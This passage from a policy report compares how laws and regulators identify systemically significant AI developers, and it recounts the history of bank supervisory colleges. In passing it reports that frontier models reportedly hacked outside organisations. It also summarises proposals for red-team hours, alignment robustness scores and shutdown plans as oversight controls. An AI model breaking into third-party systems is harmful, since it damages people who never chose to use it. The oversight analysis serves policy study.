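California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The total includes later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications as well as the original training run. The model in the earlier example, trained on 10 trillion tokens of data, would need about 1.7 trillion parameters instead of 300 billion to cross the threshold.

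A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer" under California's law. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Large ones must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

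The revenue test spares small companies the cost of the heavier duties, but it is a poor measure of danger because a well-funded start-up can train a very capable model before it sells anything. Counting affiliates' revenue does prevent a large group from avoiding the test by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with little income. Google DeepMind's revenue, for example, is counted together with the rest of Alphabet's.

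New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version based partly on the cost of training, but later amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The amendments also put a new AI oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Illinois also combines compute with revenue.

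Under each of these tests, a developer works out from its own records whether the law covers it, and no official has to name it. The state can take the developer to court if it gets this wrong or ignores its duties. This process is quick and leaves little to argue about, but it produces no reasoned decision that another authority could read. A foreign regulator would learn that a company had used a certain amount of computing power and earned a certain amount of money, but not who depends on it.

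Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both fall below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP on estimated compute. A developer in that position could still have a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Californian statute also attaches duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". According to a comparison they cite, neither concept has a direct counterpart in EU law, so two authorities could agree on how much compute a model took and still have to make separate findings.

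### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It places safety duties on the operators of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold set by government decree. Operators must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for incidents and send the results to the science ministry.

In Korea, a system must meet the compute threshold, use the most advanced technology, and pose risks that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, Korean officials indicated that they knew of no system that met every condition. The EU presumes risk from compute and leaves the provider to disprove it, whereas Korean officials must establish both the compute and the risk. Korea's approach should produce fewer false alarms, but it is harder to apply, because officials must show that a model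 is dangerous when the developer holds most of the evidence.

The Korean law has a separate test for foreign companies without an office in the country. They must appoint a local representative if they exceed any of several limits, including 1 trillion won in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, and an average of a million Korean users a day over three months. The representative gives the ministry someone in Korea to contact, which a host authority for AI otherwise often lacks, but the requirement does not make the company systemically significant. Unlike the compute thresholds, the user limit measures local use.

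Few other countries have gone even this far. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the twenty legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The paper is a working draft with data up to 30 July 2026, so the numbers may change, but most potential host authorities clearly have no test of their own to apply.

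### The EU's test for suppliers to financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. It lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, designate a technology supplier as a critical third party. Financial supervisors oversee these suppliers directly because many financial firms depend on them.

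DORA tells the authorities to consider four matters:

- **Impact.** How a large operational failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given how many financial firms use it and how large their assets are.
- **Importance of the customers.** How many systemically important institutions rely on the supplier, and how closely other firms are connected to them.
- **Critical functions.** How far financial firms rely on the supplier for functions they cannot do without, whether directly or through a subcontractor.
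- **Substitutability.** Whether real alternatives exist, and how difficult and costly it would be to move data and work to another supplier.

Supplementary rules set numerical thresholds for parts of this test. One initial threshold is that the supplier supports critical or important functions at 10% or more of the financial firms in a category, such as banks or insurers. Another is that the firms it supports in this way hold 10% or more of the category's assets. Suppliers that pass this screening then get a closer assessment of matters that are harder to quantify.

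The data come from financial firms, which must keep a register of their technology contracts and report it to their supervisors. For the first list, the authorities collected these registers in spring 2025. In July they notified the suppliers they had provisionally selected, and each supplier had six weeks to object. On 18 November 2025 the authorities published the final list of 19 suppliers, which includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

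No AI law has an equivalent of these registers, which let an authority see dependence on a supplier building up across thousands of firms without asking the supplier. However, they list the company that signed the contract, which may not be the model's developer. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud may report Amazon as its supplier, and nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through distributors. DORA's criteria cover reliance through subcontractors, so an authority can identify the developer behind the cloud company if banks report the whole chain.

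DORA also aims to give the host authority a local company to question. Once the authorities designate a supplier from outside the EU, European financial firms may keep using it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months. The authorities apply the criteria to the services of the supplier's whole group, and the published list names particular legal entities, some of them EU subsidiaries. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that control over cloud providers could still be limited. The same doubt would apply to an AI developer whose Irish subsidiary signs the contracts while engineers in San Francisco train and update the model.

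### The UK's list

The British version relies more on ministers' judgement. Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury may designate a supplier if it believes failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how important the services are to essential financial activities and the number and type of firms that receive them. It also consults the regulators and gives the supplier a chance to respond.

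The first four designations, which took effect on 13 July 2026, cover the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. National Law Review reports that the Treasury named a particular subsidiary of each American group, such as Google Cloud EMEA Limited. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft subsidiaries are also on the EU list. The EU and the UK designated these companies separately, and neither decision bound the other side, although their supervisors have a memorandum on cooperation.

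In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine. The Paypers observes that this second group extends beyond cloud computing to investment technology and payments. BlackRock is best known as an asset manager, but it also sells Aladdin, an investment platform that other financial institutions use. Its inclusion suggests that the Treasury will look at the specific service a company provides, whatever its main business.

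British regulators oversee only services that are systemic to finance, and banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. If the Treasury designated OpenAI, regulators could examine whether the models banks use would survive an outage. They would have no general power under this regime to ask whether OpenAI's next model could help someone build a weapon.

### The missing AI developers

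By early December 2026, neither list included a company whose main business is AI models. Reuters reports that several European officials speaking in Paris on 2 December expected this to change. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight of critical suppliers under DORA, said that AI companies were interested in joining the regime and were likely to meet its criteria in future, but he gave no timetable. Francesco Mazzaferro, head of the secretariat of the European Systemic Risk Board, expected AI companies to become eligible as financial firms used more of their technology. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm to be on the list "sooner rather than later".

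These were predictions by officials, and no authority has announced a decision. They are somewhat credible because the speakers are close to the process and because a supplier can itself request designation under DORA. A developer might want designation if it reassured cautious banks or replaced questions from many supervisors with questions from one.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate AI and cloud providers that are critical to finance. According to Mondaq, the committee welcomed the first four designations but said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use grew.

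### How much do UK financial firms use outside AI?

The best public evidence on dependence comes from the fourth survey of AI in finance by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. They published it on 26 October 2026. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that participation was voluntary. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that completed the full survey. The mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed after the previous survey in 2024, so comparisons between the years are uncertain.

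| Measure | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from third parties, share of all reported systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality systems, share of all reported systems | – | 16% | 7% |

Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that the third-party share of high-materiality systems, those that matter most to a firm, rose from 35% to 53%. This is the most striking result, but it needs to be read with the last row of the table. Together, the 2026 figures imply that about 3.7% of all reported systems were both highly material and from an outside supplier, down from about 5.6% in 2024. Firms reported more high-materiality systems in 2026 than in 2024, but they reported so many minor ones that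 this share fell.

Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) says that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all AI systems and 62% of the high-materiality ones, so the percentages describe a few big institutions better than the typical firm. This may be the right emphasis for financial stability, since the failure of a system at a major bank does more harm than the same failure at a small broker.

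Lewis Silkin also says that the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the provider relationships that firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of models through an API (a connection that lets a firm's software call the model directly) accounted for 54%. The cloud market is thus more concentrated, which fits the order in which regulators have designated companies. But the survey's figures give every relationship equal weight, so a bank's use of one model to summarise meetings counts as much as its use of another to screen every payment for fraud.

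Other answers are more useful for judging what would happen if a supplier failed. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. Forty percent of respondents rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% did so when looking one to three years ahead.

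The survey supports the officials who expect to designate an AI developer, since firms rely substantially on outside AI and expect the risk to grow. It does not show that any particular developer already meets the test. An authority would need to know which functions would stop, at which firms, if one company's models became unavailable, and how quickly those firms could switch. DORA's registers could provide some of this information, and supervisors would have to ask banks to run tests to get the rest.

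### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, a law the EU wrote for social media, marketplaces and search. The Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI had reported 159 million, and ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the Act, as The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) reports.

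Counting users was simple because companies supply the numbers, and the decision relied on figures OpenAI had declared, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Deciding what kind of service ChatGPT is took more judgement, since it answers questions from the web but also writes code and drafts letters. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say that the decision was long in the making, and that many of the questions it raises will be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service. OpenAI has until about the end of 2026 to comply.

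OpenAI must now assess and reduce four kinds of risk from ChatGPT: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to children and public well-being. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, partly because it looks at how many people a service reaches. But the user count covers only ChatGPT, so a hospital or bank that runs an OpenAI model inside its own software would add nothing to it. A developer that sold only to businesses could become indispensable to the European economy without approaching 45 million users.

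### One developer under every test

The tests can give very different results for the same developer, as they do for OpenAI. OpenAI does not publish the training compute of its leading models, so its position under the compute tests is inferred from the scale at which frontier developers now train. The other entries reflect public decisions.

| Law | What it measures | What receives the status | OpenAI's position in early December 2026 |
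| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision on capabilities or impact | Model | Leading models almost certainly covered; no public list |
| California, New York and Illinois | Training compute combined with revenue | Company | Almost certainly a large frontier developer in California; New York's law applies from January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Training compute of at least 10^26 operations, advanced technology and serious risk | AI system | Probably meets the compute condition; no public finding on the others |
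| EU's DORA | Financial firms' dependence on a technology supplier | Company, in some cases an EU subsidiary | Not designated |
| UK critical third parties regime | Threat to financial stability or confidence if services fail | Named company, often a subsidiary, with oversight only of its systemic services | Not designated |
| EU Digital Services Act | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Service | ChatGPT designated on 31 August 2026 |

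## What would a test of systemic significance for AI developers measure?

Each law that applies to OpenAI covers one aspect of its significance, such as the computing power behind its models or the number of people who use ChatGPT. No authority has combined these aspects into a test of the whole company, but researchers have proposed ways to do it. Before ChatGPT was released, Mark MacCarthy called for regulating some technology companies as systemically important in a Brookings article summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). The summary emphasises higher standards of cybersecurity and resilience.

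### Duties that grow with importance

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, apply the comparison with banks to AI developers. They warn that if much of an industry builds on one model, an error in that model could halt the industry, and a developer that withdrew access could ruin the businesses relying on it. They suggest that a frontier developer should have to invest in safety research in proportion to its risks, as a large bank must hold capital in proportion to its own. The developer would also have to publish basic facts about its models, their test results and its safety precautions, in detail that depends on the risk and on market concentration.

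*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) builds on this proposal. It cites an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the business market for language-model APIs in late 2025. The researchers worry mainly that a few similar models will take over decisions that many people once made separately, and will all make the same mistakes. They suggest support for new competitors and obligations that grow with a company's systemic importance, citing the deliberately empty top bucket of the bank list as a precedent.

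*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends caps on concentration as well as surcharges. It argues that companies will underinvest in preventing cyber attacks that spread, because much of the benefit goes to other companies.

However, safety research is an imperfect substitute for capital. A bank with $1 billion of capital can cover a $1 billion loss, but nobody knows how much another $1 billion of safety research would reduce the chance of an accident. A developer could also relabel ordinary engineering as safety work to reach a spending target. These proposals don't specify how an authority would calculate a developer's importance, either.

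### Calculating a safety buffer

Mehta (2026) attempts a calculation in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. Macro-prudential regulation deals with risks that build up across a whole industry rather than inside one company. His proposal covers models that developers use internally for research, testing and production, because these are often the most capable and least regulated.

The system has two layers. In the first, developers and outside testers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government clearing house. It sends each report to a specialist group that has prepared its response in advance. In the second layer, officials calculate three figures for each model and impose tighter controls on models that score badly:

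- **Effective Compute-at-Risk** estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It equals training compute × autonomy × reach. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the industry.
- **Cumulative Red-Team Hours** counts the time testers have spent attacking the model. Hours count for less if the testers work for the developer or have limited access.
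- **The Alignment Robustness Score**, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta's example is a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Multiplying by 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach gives a score of 3.15 × 10^25, below the 5 × 10^25 threshold for his strictest tier. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so Mehta uses the top of the plausible range for each factor, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the score to 6.4 × 10^25 and puts the agent in the strictest tier. Under this rule, a developer that withholds information gets a higher score.

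The agent also fails the other two measures. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on it, but these count as only 588 after weighting, below the minimum of 1,000. Its robustness score is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. The developer would have to restrict the agent's network access, suspend its ability to change production software, stop adding users and arrange independent testing.

Mehta describes all these thresholds as illustrative, and small choices in setting them have large effects. Under his weights, the developer could reach the minimum with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, without admitting another outsider. A national AI safety body would need another 1,030 hours to reach the same minimum with the limited access it has in the example, but only 412 with full access to the model.

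Mehta expects developers to try to improve their figures without reducing the risk, as banks have done with their internal risk models. The Basel Committee responded with a floor, so that a bank's own model cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation. For AI developers, he proposes using standard tables for autonomy and reach, publishing both the developer's figure and the standard one, and requiring outside audits.

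Above these figures for individual models, he would designate some companies as "Systemically Important AI Institutions" and increase the requirements on them. A company could qualify because of its capabilities, its computing power or how far other services have integrated its models. He gives no formula for deciding which companies qualify.

### The company or the model?

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest a simpler trigger. Regulation would apply to any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. The $1 billion figure is illustrative.

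One argument against compute thresholds is that they become outdated. The evidence offered is OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024, which improved through reinforcement learning and by using more computing power on each answer. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, the computing power used to generate training data, or learning that continues after release. Two states could decide differently and disagree about whether the same model is covered.

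Some dangers also arise outside any single model. A thief might steal a developer's secret training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage its safety systems. A powerful agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons could work with a weaker model that has it. Duties on the company can cover all these dangers. Such duties also avoid disputes over what counts as a new model, because the company can report at regular intervals on any major new capability it finds.

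A high spending threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance. Vipra and Korinek point out that much of this cost is fixed and that large companies can bear it more easily. A developer could try to split its spending between subsidiaries, but bank regulators already have tests for companies under common control, and there are few frontier developers to watch. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned about missing dangerous companies. If dangerous capabilities spread, companies well behind the frontier could pose serious risks while spending far less than $1 billion.

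Spending is therefore more useful for deciding which companies must supply information than for deciding which are systemically significant. The Basel Committee similarly selects the 75 largest banks and then scores them. Officials would still need to examine individual models, since a finding that a model can help design a weapon applies to that model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could combine the two approaches, as California's already does to some extent.

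### What officials could measure

An authority would need different evidence for each of the three ways a developer can be systemic.

| Source of significance | What to measure | Who holds the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence | Share of critical services that use the developer's models | Customers, their supervisors and distributors such as Amazon |
| Dependence | Time customers need to switch supplier | Often nobody, until customers test it |
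| Dependence | Cloud and chip suppliers shared with other developers | Developers and their suppliers |
| Dangerous capability | Results of capability tests | The developer, and any safety body with access |
| Dangerous capability | Computing power used to train and run models | The developer and its cloud providers |
| Dangerous capability | Internal use of unreleased models | The developer |
| Financial failure | Debts and long-term contracts | The developer, its lenders and suppliers; partly public if it is listed |

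A host authority can collect much of the evidence on dependence from hospitals and banks in its own country. For information about unreleased models, it would usually have to ask the developer or the home authority.

British financial firms already have to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the most disruption the service can tolerate. An authority could measure dependence by counting the services that would take longer to move to another model than their tolerance allows. The count would include a payment service that can tolerate four hours of disruption but needs three weeks to change models, but not a meeting-summary tool that needs the same three weeks and can wait a month, however many people use it. The 88% market share that Chin and colleagues cite doesn't measure how long services can tolerate disruption or how long they need to change models.

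The June order left two Anthropic models unavailable for 18 days, and customers' records from that period would show how quickly they found replacements. If they moved to another Anthropic model, though, the records would be little evidence of how easily they could replace the company.

Officials need to measure how long a customer takes to notice a fault, as well as how long it takes to switch. An outage is easy to notice, but *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering promptly while its answers get worse. For example, a bank's credit model might continue to score every application after the bank moves into a new market, but judge the new customers badly. The bank's monitoring would still show that the service was working. Shelby also points out that a model can be accurate, fair and well documented yet impossible to replace quickly,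 so a good safety assessment does not show how much customers depend on the model.

Replacing one developer with another also helps less if both use the same cloud provider or their models share a weakness. Mehta suggests an alert when the same technique for evading safeguards works on models from two or more developers. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes stress tests for correlated failures and an index of "monoculture" that accounts for how similar financial firms' models are. Its recommendations rest on a theoretical model, not on observed failures. Correlated failures could also occur outside finance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of content-monitoring systems that all make the same mistake about which speech to restrict. Designating one developer would do little about a weakness that all developers share, so officials would also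 have to monitor the industry as a whole.

### Debts, contracts and the expectation of a rescue

A developer's financial importance depends on who would lose money if it collapsed. *Identifying systemically important companies in the entire liability network* (2018) examined debts between banks and other companies in Austria. It found that companies could be systemically important mainly because of their position in the network, and that banks and companies of similar importance could differ greatly in size. Debts between banks accounted for only 29% of total systemic risk in 2008. The researchers reconstructed the network from incomplete data, so the 29% figure is less reliable than the general findings.

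For AI, this means a developer's market value is a poor measure of its systemic significance. If a developer failed to pay for a $10 billion contract, it could bankrupt a data-centre builder with $4 billion of capital, while a cloud company with $400 billion would survive easily. An authority would have to compare the size of each large contract with the other party's ability to absorb the loss. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the FSB is particularly concerned about cross-investment between AI companies and major cloud providers, which could spread shocks between markets and countries.

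An official finding that a developer is too important to fail could make it even more important. Lenders might expect the government to rescue the developer and therefore charge it lower interest rates, which could help it expand faster than its rivals.

Regulators could reduce this danger by protecting the service without protecting the shareholders. They could require a designated developer to prepare a plan for another operator to keep its models running for a fixed period while customers moved elsewhere. A trained model still exists after its owner becomes insolvent, but someone must pay for the chips and staff. Mehta proposes plans for retiring or shutting down dangerous models, partly because preparing them would reveal hidden dependencies. The two kinds of plan could conflict if a model were both indispensable and dangerous, because a government might have reason both to keep it running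 and to stop it.

### Harm from a developer that has not failed

Unlike the bank score, a test for AI developers must cover more than failure, because a developer can cause harm while it is solvent and its service is working normally. FSB chair Andrew Bailey warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about such harm in a letter on 31 August 2026. According to the FSB (2026), the most immediate concern is the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk.

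An attacker could use a model to find a flaw in software that many banks share, then break into several of them at once, even if none were customers of the developer. FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats* reports Bailey's concern that if firms have to fix flaws much faster, testing may not keep up and the fixes themselves could disrupt services.

Bailey also wrote that these risks "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports his view that many jurisdictions lack effective procedures for managing the development and release of frontier models. It also notes that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reportedly hacked outside organisations. If those reports are right, a model can harm people who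 never chose to use it, and a test that counted only a developer's customers would miss them.

The letter is a warning and does not measure any developer's significance. Other officials have been more specific about capability. In May the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA said that current frontier models already exceeded a skilled practitioner's cyber abilities, and worked faster and at lower cost, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Bank for International Settlements bulletin *A Mythos moment?* (2026) points out that the models also strengthen defences, though the costs may favour attackers. The medium-term effect depends partly on who can obtain the most advanced models and the computing power to run them. Officials should therefore record who has access to a model and how well the developer protects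 it from theft, as well as what it can do.

### Scoring ten developers

Suppose an authority scores ten frontier developers the way regulators score banks, on five equally weighted measures. The average developer scores 10%. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 30% | 10% |
| Critical users | 3% | 20% |
| Services that are slow to switch | 3% | 20% |
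| Use of shared cloud and chip suppliers | 3% | 20% |
| Debts and contracts | 3% | 20% |
| **Overall score** | **8.4%** | **18%** |

Developer A's score is (30 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 5, or 8.4%. Its models are far more capable than Developer B's, but its score is below the average and less than half of Developer B's. An authority that designated only companies with above-average scores would not designate Developer A.

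Giving capability more weight would help, but the increase needed would leave much less of the score for dependence and financial failure, which it is also meant to cover. Developer A reaches the 10% average when capability makes up about 26% of the score, and overtakes Developer B at about 46%.

The case is also likely to be common. Mythos had few users at first because its developer restricted access over what the model could do, and a developer that restricts a dangerous model lowers its own score.

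Multiplying the measures, as Mehta does, has a similar effect. On his central estimate of its autonomy, the agent in his example would need a reach of about 0.24 to enter the strictest tier. He adds a small minimum for reach so that an isolated frontier model does not score zero, but with a minimum of 0.05, for example, the agent would have only about a fifth of the score needed for that tier. He partly addresses this by letting officials tighten controls as soon as a model crosses a danger threshold in testing, whatever its other figures.

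A share of capability is an odd measure. If all ten developers had models that could help an amateur attack a power grid, each might have only a 10% share and look unremarkable. The British statement compared models with a skilled human, which is a better basis for a threshold because it does not depend on what other developers have built.

### A separate trigger for capability

An authority could instead set separate triggers for capability, dependence and financial exposure, and designate a developer that meets any of them. The developer's duties would depend on which trigger it met. A developer with dangerous models would face testing and security requirements, while one that hospitals depend on would need continuity plans and would have to give notice before withdrawing a model. A small developer could avoid most duties until its models became dangerous or others came to depend on it.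 A start-up with a very capable model would still face a barrier to entry, but the danger would justify at least some of the cost of compliance.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a capability trigger, under which rules apply only once a developer finds a dangerous property, gives developers a reason not to look for one. Their spending threshold could help, because every company above it would have to test its models and report the results. Officials could also borrow Mehta's rule for incomplete disclosure and treat an untested capability as if it were near the top of the plausible range.

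Designation may also bring prestige. A developer could advertise an official finding of exceptional capability as proof that its product is the best, and a customer might mistake closer oversight for a certificate of safety. The authority could make both less likely by publishing the specific risk behind each designation and the resulting duties, instead of a ranking of developers.

The triggers would also need different timetables. Hospitals and banks change suppliers slowly enough for an annual review of dependence, but a model that appeared just after an annual capability review could circulate for almost a year before the next one. Mehta would base his calculations on periods of weeks to a few quarters. Even a threshold based on human skill can go out of date as defences improve or freely available models gain the same ability. A capability finding could therefore expire after six months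 unless officials retested the model and renewed the finding.

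## How do supervisory colleges work, and when have they failed?

A host authority that wants evidence about a developer's unreleased models usually has to get it from the home authority or from a company in another country. Bank supervisors have faced a similar problem for fifty years. They deal with it through supervisory colleges, where a bank's home and host authorities meet regularly. The home authority usually chairs the college. Most colleges only exchange information and coordinate work, but in the European Union, members must also try to agree on how much capital the bank needs.

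### The Concordat of 1975

In June 1974 German officials closed Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. It was still morning in New York, and banks that had already paid Herstatt in marks did not receive the dollars it owed them. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* traces the first agreement on supervising international banks to the confusion that followed. The Basel Committee first met in February 1975, according to the Bank of England's *Developments in co-operation among banking supervisory*, and in September it issued its *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), which became known as the Concordat.

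The Concordat divided supervision between home and host authorities. The host would be mainly responsible for checking that a foreign bank's local offices had enough cash to pay their debts on time. The home authority would supervise the solvency of foreign branches, which are legally part of the parent, and the host would supervise the solvency of subsidiaries. These were recommendations, which members undertook to follow as far as their powers allowed.

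The collapse of the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano in 1982 exposed a gap in the arrangement, because neither Italy nor Luxembourg accepted responsibility for the bank's Luxembourg holding company. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1983) replaced the Concordat and added consolidated supervision. Supervisors now accepted that they could not be sure a bank was sound unless they could examine its business worldwide.

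### The BCCI college

Consolidated supervision requires a willing home authority, which the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) lacked. BCCI held charters in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, ran its business from London and divided its accounts between two auditors. Luxembourg's supervisor estimated that 98% of the group's activities were outside its jurisdiction, and in 1985 it suggested that BCCI set up a British company, which would have made the Bank of England the lead regulator. The Bank of England discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, one of its executive directors, later explained to Parliament: "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate."

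According to *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate subcommittee's report on the BCCI affair, Luxembourg then pressed for a college as a second-best solution. In Hansard (1991), a minister explained that supervisors had long wanted to monitor the group as a whole, and that BCCI's appointment of a single auditor, Price Waterhouse, in late 1987 made this easier. Supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Spain met in the spring of 1988.

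At that first meeting the supervisors discussed BCCI's very large loans to a few borrowers, including shareholders of an American bank, First American. BCCI secretly controlled First American, which the Federal Reserve could not legally have allowed had it known. American supervisors had the strongest reason to ask about the loans, but they were not at the meeting. Lord Justice Bingham, who led the British inquiry into BCCI, found that the supervisors who attended did not examine the loans in detail or ask for a timetable to reduce them. They considered inviting Hong Kong, the Cayman Islands and perhaps the United States to join, but BCCI's representative objected that so large a college would be unmanageable.

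By early 1990 Price Waterhouse had told the Bank of England that it had found fraud at BCCI. The Bank of England tried to rescue BCCI with money from Abu Dhabi, whose government and ruling family were BCCI's main shareholders, and let BCCI move its head office and records there. According to the Senate report, the Bank of England also withheld information the Federal Reserve had requested about the First American loans, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. Supervisors closed BCCI on 5 July 1991, when a New York prosecutor was already close to indicting it.

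According to the International Compliance Association's *The BCCI Scandal*, the Bank of England called the report's conclusions "extraordinary" and said they had "no factual basis". Its governor had argued that any public hint of trouble would destroy a bank, and that supervisors could not close every bank where they found an act of fraud. This is a reasonable argument against a public warning, but a much weaker reason to keep the Federal Reserve uninformed, since the Fed also had an interest in avoiding a panic.

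### Stricter rules after 1991

The Basel Committee decided that its principles were sound but needed more force. Its *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992) turned some of them into standards that G10 supervisors expected each other to meet. Every international bank was to have a home authority capable of supervising the whole group and entitled to collect information from the bank's foreign offices. A bank would need consent from both the home and host authorities before opening an office abroad. If the host authority found that these standards were not met, it could restrict or prohibit the bank's operations.

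The United States put the main requirement into law with a 1991 act that barred a foreign bank from entering the country unless its home authority supervised it on a consolidated basis. In 1995 the European Union required banks to have their head office in the same member state as their registered office, which ruled out BCCI's arrangement.

These reforms did not change each country's insolvency law. The Basel Committee's *The insolvency liquidation of a multinational bank* (1992) used BCCI to show why host countries try to keep a failing bank's money within their borders. American law treats a foreign bank's local branch much like a separate company and requires that the branch's creditors be paid first. British and Luxembourg law puts all the bank's creditors into one pool.

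Suppose a failed bank has $300 million of assets in New York and owes $200 million there. It has another $400 million of assets elsewhere and owes $1 billion there. If all the assets were pooled, every creditor would get about 58 cents on the dollar. Under the American approach, the New York creditors are paid in full and the remaining $100 million goes to the home liquidator, so the other creditors get 50 cents. Even if the two supervisors agree completely about the bank's condition, the American supervisor therefore has a reason to demand that the bank move assets to New York while it is still open, and the home supervisor has a reason to refuse.

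### Membership and meetings

The current international guidance is the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014). The home supervisor designs the college and chooses its members from countries where the bank has a relevant subsidiary or a significant branch. It should consider how important the local business is to the bank and how important the bank is locally. If a host supervisor designates the local bank as systemically important, that counts in favour of a seat but does not guarantee one. A host left out of the college can ask why.

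Many colleges have two levels. A core college consists of the few supervisors responsible for the main risk-taking parts of the group, and may have only two members. A universal college includes more host supervisors, who usually get more general information. The Committee observes that information sharing can get worse as membership grows, so this division makes sense for the core members. It works less well for a small country that depends heavily on the bank, because its supervisor has few other ways to learn about the parent.

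The core colleges of the largest banks should meet in person at least once a year and keep in touch through calls and a secure website in between. Members share risk assessments, stress-test results, plans for capital and cash, and news of enforcement action. The bank's managers may attend part of a meeting to present their strategy and answer questions. Supervisors can also divide up work or inspect banks together. Some have made joint visits to examine the internal models that banks use to estimate how much capital they need.

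A written agreement usually covers what information members may share and how they must protect it, although it cannot override national secrecy laws. The Committee advises against making these agreements too prescriptive, because that may leave supervisors less free to talk. Joint work does not relieve any supervisor of its legal responsibilities, and outside the EU each supervisor normally makes its own decision.

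### Joint decisions in the EU

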